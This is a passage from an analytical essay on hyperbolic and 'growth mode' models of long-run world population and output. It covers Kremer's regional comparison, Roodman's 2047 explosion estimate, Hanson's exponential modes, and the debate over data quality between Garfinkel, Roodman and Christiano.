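Kremer's most original test, which does not depend on dates, compares the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas separated when the ice age ended around 10,000 BC. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have developed technology faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
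|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the world's regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

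That is suggestive, but four regions make a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size. The model also fits the ranking better than it fits the numbers. Matching the Old World's density requires a slope about six times as steep as the one in Kremer's regressions, and even then the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' estimated population.

Birchenall objects that Eurasia had better crops and animals to domesticate, and proposes sub-Saharan Africa as a fairer comparison with the Americas. Both run mainly north to south and had few species suitable for domestication, and the Sahara kept Africa partly isolated. Africa had more people and faster population growth after farming began, yet the Americas had more cities, and Teotihuacán in Mexico was among the ten largest in the world around the year 400. Genetic diversity tends to be greater where populations have been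 large, and it suggests that most people lived in Africa before agriculture. But farming started later there than in other centres.

This weakens Kremer's case but doesn't overturn it. Cities are only one sign of technology, and Africans smelted iron, which nobody in the Americas did. High genetic diversity can also mean that a population is old rather than large. Still, the comparison does show that geography and institutions can outweigh population size for thousands of years, so the feedback is at best a tendency for the world as a whole.

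### How the loop broke

By the start of 2025, the 1960 formula required population to grow by 53% a year, which would take more than one baby a year for every woman and girl alive. Population could not keep following the formula, and Kremer's fuller model explains why it diverged.

His simple version assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once. In reality, population takes time to grow, so technology that improves faster and faster must eventually outpace it, and income per person starts to rise. At first, higher incomes speed up population growth because fewer people die. As incomes rise further, families choose to have fewer children, because time spent raising them costs more in lost wages, especially for women, and because children need more years of education. Population growth therefore peaks and then falls. Demographers call this shift from high death and birth rates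 to low ones the demographic transition.

Kremer expected prosperity, rather than famine or pollution, to slow population growth. The von Foerster paper had assumed that only deliberate policy or disaster could hold the population down.

The transition cut one link in the feedback. More people may still mean more ideas, but more output no longer means more people. (Some forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI could repair the loop by taking the place of the missing people.)

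### A later end date

Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists, knew that population growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1970, but they still thought a hyperbola was the right description. Using data up to 1998, they first got an end date of 2078. They then added waves around the curve that come faster as the end date approaches, varied which data points they included, and got 2052, plus or minus ten years. World output and share prices pointed to about the same time.

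They expected the date to mark a change of regime, not a point at which anything became infinite, and they saw the slowdown since 1970 as the start of that change. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction stops it. But on this reading, both acceleration and deceleration count as support. Share prices offered a clearer test. Their curve for the Dow Jones index reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, so reaching 100,000 in 2026 would have meant more than doubling in two years.

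The population data were not good enough to settle the date. Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette could fit them with end dates of 2030, 2040 or 2050 by using exponents of 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14, respectively.

### The fits of 2025

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted one divided by population, which turns a hyperbola with B equal to 1 into a straight line. He found that no single hyperbola fits the past 12,000 years. Population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up slowly, on a curve with an end date of 3130. From about 1700, the line turned steeply down towards an end date of 2030. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Yakovenko attributes the break to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. If so, the famous hyperbola describes only the past three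 centuries.

After 2000 the data bend away from his line. To describe this, he borrowed a formula from quantum physics that replaces the singularity with a peak in the same year. Under this formula, population reaches 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062. This is the weakest part of the paper, because the formula doesn't account for births or ages and makes the decline a mirror image of the rise. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has grown by roughly 70 million a year since, so it has probably already passed the supposed maximum.

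Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, instead used growth rates calculated from 206 smoothed data points. They also found hyperbolic growth in the industrial era, from about 1680 to 1966, with a projected end date of 2026. Since 1966 the growth rate has fallen steadily, and population has followed a curve proportional to (t - 1919)^1.1, which is close to a straight line. They see a burst of hyperbolic growth in early farming times, where Yakovenko sees a constant growth rate. Smoothing such sparse figures can easily create or hide a burst, so we can't tell from the older data who is right.

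The two papers agree closely on the three centuries with the best records but differ sharply on the future. Yakovenko's formula reaches its peak in four years, while the other has no peak and, if extended, gives about 13 billion people in the mid-2080s.

### When population will peak

Demographers work from births, deaths and ages, and their projections fall between those two. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, as Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports. In a newer estimate, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their August paper. They expect this because birth rates are now falling quickly in poor countries as well as rich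 ones.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that women now have about 2.2 children each, or fewer, and that 2026 may be the first year in which world fertility is too low to replace the population. The population will still grow for decades because so many people are young. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Families reached that size by 2026, the year of his predicted doomsday, mostly without such a mechanism.

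## Twelve thousand years of world output in one model

Von Foerster's formula failed because richer families had fewer children. Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth because output per person has kept rising, so output is a better place to look for continuing acceleration. David Roodman's paper, the source of the growth equation in the first section, is the most careful statistical test for such acceleration. Roodman wrote it in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. It fits one equation to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

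He calls the exercise an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the statistics of past cases rather than the details of the present one. The usual inside view is that population growth will fade, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

### Where the figures come from

Roodman calculated world output by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, 4 million people at $400 each gives $1.6 billion. These are 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

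| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| AD 1 | 168 | $467 | $78 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

Maddison estimated incomes for AD 1, for 1000 and for various years from 1500 on. Roodman filled the earlier gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This crude rule makes world income dip slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Europeans who survived the Black Death became better off. Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones to allow for their uncertainty.

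Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population grew about 110-fold, while income per person grew by little more than half. The early part of the output series therefore mostly reflects population growth, and a good fit there adds little to what Kremer had already found. The later part is different because income per person has grown nearly as much as population since 1500.

Roodman used one figure per decade from 1950 on, even though annual figures exist. Growth tends to rebound after a recession and slow after a boom, and in annual data this could make the long-run tendency to accelerate look weaker than it is. Using decade figures leaves 36 data points in the whole series.

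### Growth, depreciation and shocks

The equation is

dY = (s\*Y^(1+B) + δ\*Y) dt + σ\*Y^(1+B/2) dW

Y is GWP, dt is a very short step in time, and dW is a random draw for that step. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate over a short period as the sum of three parts:

growth rate = s\*Y^B + δ + shock

The first part, the hyperbolic term from the first section, here represents people reinvesting some of what they produce in tools, skills, children and new ideas. The second part, δ, is depreciation, which is negative because people lose skills and forget techniques. It is estimated at only about 0.003% a year, so it matters only when growth is extremely slow. The third part covers plagues, wars, lucky inventions and everything else the equation leaves out. A typical one-year shock has size σ\*Y^(B/2).

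Including the shocks in the equation fixes a weakness of ordinary curve fitting. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted population to the calendar date, so in their model a plague is a temporary dip that doesn't change the curve's later path. In Roodman's equation, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and the effects can last for centuries. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't taken off by 5000 CE.

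Kremer's regressions related growth to size, but they gave each period a single random error, whether it lasted five years or five thousand. They left out how a shock early in a long period changes growth later in that period. Roodman's equation applies at every instant, so it gives consistent results for periods of any length. He tested both methods on artificial histories generated by his own equation with B set to 0.552, which gave his method an advantage. It recovered B with a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's.

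The equation also has a basis in economics. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for general readers, gives an example in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Suppose that over a generation people reinvest enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can then add four units to each input instead of one, which takes each from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because technology raises the yield of all the other inputs.

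The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman objects that the model assumes steady growth and so doesn't explain it.

### An explosion in 2047

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth at one constant rate over the whole 12,000 years. But hardly anyone holds that view, and the test does not address a history made of several exponential eras.

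When output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so it goes up by about 46%. The next doubling then takes 68% as long, or about a third less time. GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If each later doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, the remaining doublings add up to

13.0 + 8.9 + 6.1 + 4.1 + ... = 41 years

This puts the finite-time singularity, which Roodman calls the explosion, in 2060. His own median date is 2047, with a 95% margin of error of 16 years either way.

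The fitted date is earlier because the equation works out the growth rate from the size of the economy alone, without using the rate at which it has recently grown. With GWP in billions of dollars, s is 0.000147, so growth in 2019 should have been

0.000147 \* 73,640^0.552 = 0.071

or about 7% a year. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. At 7.1% the time left is 1/(B\*g), or 26 years, which gives 2045, and the shocks move the median back to 2047.

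Even 2060 is on the early side, because a curve with this B would have been growing by about 4.4% a year at the end of a 19-year doubling, while actual growth from 2010 to 2019 averaged 3.6%.

In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^-69. It is so small because output can avoid exploding only if the economy becomes so tiny that depreciation outweighs reinvestment and output dwindles to nothing. The tipping point is an output of about $69 million a year, so shocks would have to shrink the 2019 economy to a millionth of its size. The equation includes no ceiling on output, no resource limits and no decline in birth rates, so the figure is useless as an estimate of the real-world probability.

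### How firm is the date?

Roodman repeated the calculation with different data.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
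| Preferred data, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's GWP estimates, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date of the explosion. Output in 10,000 BCE is about a third of the preferred estimate in the lowered version and nearly three times the estimate in the raised version, yet the date moves by only three or four years. The treatment of recent decades matters much more. Switching to annual figures after 1950 delays the explosion by 26 years, more than the stated margin of error.

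The last two rows are the most damaging to the forecast. Fitting the equation to data up to 2000 gives a median of 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data delays it by sixteen years. Fitting it to the economic historian De Long's estimates gives a median date that has already passed.

The same equation gives different explosion dates for other quantities. For population, B is almost the same, at 0.56, but the median explosion year moves to 2175. The median year is 2028 for world income per person and 2065 for income per person in France, which Roodman used to represent the richest economies. He considers the equation less suitable for these series, and the two income fits are poor. Simulations of both income series starting in 10,000 BCE typically explode before 6600 BCE.

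### Was the industrial revolution a surprise?

On a chart with suitably stretched axes, the GWP series lies close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. Actual output also stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. The fit is less precise than those percentiles suggest, because the simulated histories take off thousands of years apart, which makes the middle of the range wide. The simulations also use an equation fitted to the same data they are compared with.

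Roodman therefore ran a harder test. He fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years many times and compared the results with actual output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so only about one in twenty had grown as much. He then added 1820 to the data, forecast 1870, and repeated the process through 2019. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had by then refitted the equation to include the earlier high results. The last four results, from 1990 to 2019, were all at low percentiles.

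If the equation were right, the 14 results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100 with no pattern in their order, but they come in runs. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

Putting actual GWP into the fitted equation shows how the misses changed over time.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation, at the start | Actual average |
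|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950 to 1970 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1970 to 1990 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1990 to 2010 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation captures the broad rise in growth, which is impressive for one formula covering growth rates that differ a hundredfold. But actual growth was well below its predictions for most of the time before 1700, well above them from 1870 to 1970, and has fallen further and further below them since 1990. The equation predicts that the growth rate doubled between 1970 and 2010, but it hardly changed.

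### The forecast since 2019

Growth since Roodman finished the paper offers a small test of his model on new data. World output shrank by 2.7% in 2020, grew by 6.7% in 2021, and grew by between 3.3% and 3.8% in each of the next three years, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The IMF's October forecast, as reported in Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026), puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. By these figures, the world economy is about 23% larger in 2026 than in 2019, an average gain of 3% a year. The comparison is fair because Roodman also used IMF growth rates for the last years of his series.

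On the central path of his model, output would be about 70% larger than in 2019 and growing by around 9% a year. The pandemic explains only a little of the gap, since growth of 3.5% in both 2020 and 2021 would still have left the economy only about 27% larger.

Even so, the result does not refute the model. Under the model, output this low by 2026 had a probability of roughly one in six. But the probability is that high only because the model's shocks are so large, and the result would clearly refute a model with the same central path and realistic shocks. At the size of the 2019 economy, a typical one-year shock in Roodman's model is about 10% of world output, whereas the pandemic, the worst global downturn in decades, left output less than 3% lower. Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the growth term to keep the mathematics solvable, and he warns that this may misstate how random history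 is.

If the fitted equation starts from output in 2026 instead of 2019, the median explosion moves from 2047 to about 2051.

### Roodman's reading

Roodman, like others who work with hyperbolas, expects the equation to stop holding before output becomes infinite, and he looks for what it leaves out.

The model omits, for example, the time inventions take to spread. Such delays prevent output from becoming infinite, but would still allow it to become enormous. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to such growth, because machines that could plan and act as well as people would open up new kinds of production.

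The model also leaves out natural resources. He added them in a simulation with several inputs, where sunlight slowly builds up the resources and production uses them up. The extra resources brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the explosion exhausted them, and output fell to almost nothing. He does not offer this as a forecast, partly because the people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run out. But it does show that accelerating growth can fit the past without implying that output will rise forever.

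Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries suggest, and that it could spike, collapse or do both. The warning is reasonable, but it rests more on his equation than on the data. He objects that Solow's model produces steady growth only because Solow assumed it, but his own model produces instability in much the same way, by assuming that every input, including the number of people, grows when output does.

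### Why it says little about when

The fitted model gives a 50% chance that world growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. That is about ten times the recent rate and would count as explosive growth. There are good reasons not to read the date as a forecast of transformative AI, even though AI seems the only plausible way to reach such a rate by then.

The forecast starts from 7% growth, a rate the world has not reached. With B at 0.55, the time left is 91 years at 2% growth, 45 years at 4% and 26 years at 7%. Going from 2% to 4% takes about half of the 91 years. Starting at 7% therefore assumes that the slowest part of the acceleration is already complete.

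Scaling the model down so that growth in 2020 is 3.5%, roughly the world average over the previous twenty years, moves the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to about 2075. Scaling it to 2%, closer to growth in the richest economies, moves the date to 2110 or later, though 2% may be too pessimistic if recent decades were unusually slow. Both versions use the same history and the same kind of curve as the original, but they put explosive growth decades later.

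The model also has a deeper problem. Like Kremer's simple version, it assumes that more output still brings more people, but the demographic transition broke that link in the leading economies from around 1880. The equation could still produce explosive growth with a constant population, but research would have to yield larger gains than the steady growth of the past century suggests it does. Models that drop the link from output to population can account for both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since. They imply that growth will slow if population levels off.

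AI could restore the link between output and the number of minds, because a richer economy could build more computers and run more artificial workers on them. Roodman's curve would then be relevant again. But using the curve to predict when advanced AI will arrive is circular, because the forecast assumes that more output already brings more minds, which won't be true until AI makes it so.

The curve is also an uncertain guide to how quickly growth would accelerate afterwards. The historical estimate of B reflects how fast people had children, how much food they needed and how much of their effort went into new ideas, along with one-off changes such as the institutions of the industrial revolution. AI systems can be copied in minutes, need electricity and chips instead of food, and might find research either easier or harder than people do. Their owners or governments might also decide not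 to give them some tasks. Any of these differences could make growth accelerate much faster or more slowly than a B of 0.55 implies.

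## Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman's equation treats twelve thousand years of growth as a single process. Many economic historians instead describe long periods of roughly constant growth (growth modes) separated by rare transitions, most importantly the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution. In this view, the economy grows faster today than in 1500 much more because it works differently than because it is larger.

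### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) built what he believed was the first formal model of this kind. He used De Long's estimates of world output but replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures based partly on genetics. The resulting series has 54 data points and begins with about 10,000 people in 2 million BC.

The simplest version of the model is a sum:

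output = hunting + farming + industry

Each term grows at its own constant rate from the start, and the economy grows at roughly the rate of the largest term. The faster terms begin so small that they make no visible difference for a long time. When a faster term catches up, the economy's growth speeds up and then settles at that term's rate.

Three terms fitted badly, because growth after 1700 sped up too gradually for a plain sum. A fourth term with a doubling time of 58 years solved the problem and brought the average error down to 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. But Hanson could not say what the fourth term represented, and he labelled it with question marks. He preferred a version with three terms and an extra number, a, for each transition:

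output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed compared with the mode before | Doublings of output it caused |
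|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The mode before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

The model's transition is so gradual that industry becomes the largest part of the economy only in 2020. When farming and industry are equal in size, the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs. Farming adds almost nothing, and industry's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6% a year, so the model predicts that the world economy would grow by almost 6% a year in 2020 and slightly faster afterward. Actual growth has averaged about 3% a year since 2019. Hanson's data show faster growth over the twentieth century than Roodman's, about 3.7%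 a year compared with 3%, but that explains only part of the gap.

Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth and put the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The four-term version's result is impressive, although he had chosen the number of terms after seeing the whole series. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than dates.

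### Dating the next mode

Hanson estimated how fast the next mode would be by assuming that it would speed up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier transitions. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks.

The date is harder. If industry were to last for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976. Hanson therefore also tried counting how often each mode's own term doubled while it was the largest. Farming's term doubled about 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020. For industry, that many doublings would take

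7.6 × 6.3 = 48 years

which puts the next transition in about 2067. Using hunting's count gives 2075, and using the count for brain size gives 2120.

The four-term version gives dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The dates from the two versions span two centuries, and three of them had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message announcing an early version of the paper, had given a doubling time of between one month and four years. The history had not changed by the time of the revision, so the move to about two weeks came from how he modelled it.

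All of this is based on two transitions in the human economy and a third inferred by comparing people with the brains of animals. The abstract of a later version is suitably cautious in saying that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

### How people made the early figures

The two readings differ most about the millennia between the first farms and the first factories. Growth should have sped up throughout that period if it depends on the size of the economy, but stayed at about the same rate if farming was a single growth mode. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel (2020) looked for the speed-up and found very little evidence of it.

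Much of the problem is the data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces most of Maddison's population figures before 1500 to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer and De Long used the atlas too. The fits by Kremer, Hanson and Roodman therefore share many of the same guesses, which makes their agreement about the distant past weak evidence.

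McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't "just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how they made their population estimates. For Burma, their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but they gave figures back to 400 BC. They had England's population growing by exactly 750,000 between 1600 and 1650, and by the same amount in the next fifty years. For 35% of countries, they used the same growth rate between AD 1 and 1000. They also inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so using their figures to measure economic growth is partly circular.

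The most important guess is the world population in AD 1. McEvedy and Jones defended theirs by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. Whether growth sped up during the farming era depends on this number. The usual estimates imply that population grew 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.06% a year from then to 1500. But if 234 million people were alive in AD 1, instead of about 170 million, the growth rate was the same in both periods, and nobody knows the population of the Roman-era world well enough to rule that out.

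Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to these population figures. Starting with data from 10,000 BC and adding later periods one at a time, he found that B was not significantly above 0 until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, B could be anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was above 0, but mostly because of one period, 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

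These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because McEvedy and Jones assumed roughly constant growth until the late Middle Ages. A researcher who finds constant growth in their figures may just be recovering that assumption. Garfinkel puts little weight on the regressions and says that we are mostly ignorant about growth before modern times.

### Counting charcoal

Radiocarbon dates offer evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas. People leave behind charcoal, bones and other remains that archaeologists can date, so a century with many dated remains probably had more people than one with few. The method is imperfect because old remains decay, archaeologists dig more in some places than in others, and people may leave more or less rubbish when their way of life changes.

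In the regional studies Garfinkel reviewed, most population growth came in short bursts, which researchers often linked to the start of intensive farming. Afterwards, the population often levelled off or fell. Growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, which would mean growth did not clearly accelerate between the two periods. He thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon evidence is useless on this question.

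More recent work covers more of the world. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used a global database to follow eight regions over up to 14,000 years. They dated the main shift to a larger population in each:

| Region | Main shift (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Middle East | 10,400 |
| Europe | 6,400 |
| East Asia | 5,700 |
| South America | 4,500 |
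| West Africa | 3,900 |
| North America | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 2,600 |
| Australia | 2,300 |

These dates are hard to reconcile with a single worldwide jump, because they span eight thousand years. Many local jumps at different times could add up to a fairly smooth world total. Australia is on the list even though its people were still foragers, so farming cannot explain every shift.

Within each region, population grew in waves that lasted 365 years on average. Among both foragers and farmers, the growth rate rose with population at first and then fell. Lima and colleagues take this as a sign that the population-ideas feedback operated long before the industrial revolution, which they see as the same process with fossil fuels added. The evidence doesn't establish this, because they smoothed the data with a 200-year average and then selected the periods of growth. Almost any smooth wave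 that starts and ends near zero growth has a growth rate that rises and then falls, whatever caused it. The waves also stopped, so they show repeated bursts of growth but provide little evidence about whether growth sped up from one millennium to the next.

It is also unclear how general the declines were. Researchers have inferred population booms and busts after farming arrived in several parts of the world, but they do not know whether early farming itself caused them (Roe and Hinz 2024, *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*).

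### A jump that looks like a curve

Fits to the whole of history show a clear acceleration despite the poor early data, and Garfinkel gives an example of how a single jump could produce this result. A series that doesn't grow at all before 1700 and grows by a steady 2% a year afterwards has no gradual acceleration, but fitting the growth equation to it still gives a B significantly above 0.

In a simple example, the size stays at 100 for ten periods until 1700, and six fifty-year periods follow. The curve that best fits the growth rates has a B of 0.33, with a standard error of 0.11.

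| Start of period | Size | Actual growth | Growth from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 100 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1700 | 100 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1750 | 269 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1800 | 724 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1850 | 1,950 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 1900 | 5,248 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 14,127 | 2% | 2.5% |

By 2000 the fitted curve is growing 3.5% a year, and it reaches infinity in about 2087, even though the growth rate has not changed for three centuries. A positive B over the whole of history therefore shows that growth is faster now than it used to be, but not whether the change was gradual.

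### Roodman's reply

Roodman replied under the review that Garfinkel was often testing the wrong claim. In much of the review, Garfinkel argues against B = 1, the value in Kremer's model. But growth accelerates towards a singularity for any B above 0, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule out acceleration or Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 for output. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. The fits to data before 1700 give a range of -0.2 to 0.5 for B, which is compatible with either constant growth or fairly strong acceleration.

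Roodman also objected that critics, and most others who fit curves to history, never specify what errors their model allows. If a model is a curve plus an error that can be anything, every curve fits the data, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. Standard regressions assume that errors are independent. When the curve has the wrong shape, the errors come in runs above or below it, and Kremer did test for such runs.

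The objection is sound, and the example above illustrates it. The fitted curve is too high before 1700, too low for the next two centuries and too high after 1950, so a runs test would detect a pattern in the errors. But the errors in Roodman's own equation follow much the same order. A jump would produce this pattern. Truly hyperbolic growth could also produce it if growth sped up by chance in the nineteenth century and slowed when birth rates fell, but that explanation needs two departures from the curve.

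Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all behind us, but he doubts that episodes make a singularity less likely. In Hanson's preferred model, the next mode doubles output every 2.3 weeks. If it lasts for eight doublings, it ends after 18 weeks. The mode after that, 140 times as fast, would last less than a day, and the one after that less than ten minutes. The next mode and all later ones would together take a little over four months, so a sequence of ever faster modes like this converges on a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does. Hanson does not extend the sequence that far because he expects physical limits to end it first.

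Roodman also finds the sum of exponentials hard to believe as a theory. Taken literally, it implies that industry already existed in 2 million BC and only needed time to grow large enough to notice. A satisfactory theory would explain how the state of the economy at one moment produces a jump at the next, and he had not seen a simple one that did. Garfinkel points to models in which an industrial sector takes over once technology reaches a certain level. These models show that jumps are possible in principle, but they don't show that one happened.

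### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also replied, agreeing that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. In his view, this removes one piece of evidence for a continuous curve, and the choice between the two readings must depend on other considerations.

One of these is simplicity. A model with three modes has more free parameters than a hyperbola, and a model with more free parameters will fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's preferred version has eight: three growth rates, three starting sizes and two for the transitions. Roodman's equation has four. Hanson compares average errors of 1.8% and 10% without adjusting for this.

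Christiano also thinks that technology normally improves continuously, because people learn by doing, talk to each other and build on the tools they inherit. He accepts that farming could have caused a jump, because total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and growth speeds up once the food they grow becomes a large part of the total. He sees no equally clear reason for a jump around 1800. The best data, which cover the period after 1500, show growth rising in several steps over four centuries, a pattern that three exponentials fit very badly.

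Garfinkel answers that a messy transition is still a transition. Growth after 1500 owed a lot to a one-off event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in Europe and Asia. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, and fossil fuels removed that limit. He also cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that labour-saving machines became profitable first in England because it had unusually high wages and cheap coal.

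Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thinks they plainly did change within a few centuries, even if nobody has fully explained why. A later paper, *Spread of the cycles* (2024), similarly describes the industrial revolution as a set of new feedbacks, in which specialisation, energy supply, transport and invention each reinforced their own growth.

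The strongest evidence for Garfinkel's side is geographical. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but made little technical progress while Britain industrialised. South Korea's economy has grown up to ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, a gap that population cannot explain. Christiano treats such differences as noise. If China would have industrialised a few centuries later, the error is small for a model that covers the past twelve thousand years. Many historians doubt that China was on course to industrialise at all, and curve fitting cannot settle that question.

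The historian Anton Howes added that world totals may never be enough to answer the question, because the size of an invention's sector limits its effect on total output. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed the total, because most of the economy was farming. Technology could therefore have been accelerating for centuries before output did, or a sudden change in one sector could have taken centuries to appear in the total.

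On balance, there is strong evidence that growth sped up between about 1500 and 1950, but only weak evidence that this continued an older acceleration. Roodman and Christiano show that a continuous curve remains possible, but their arguments do not make up for the missing data.

### What a forecaster can do with a jump

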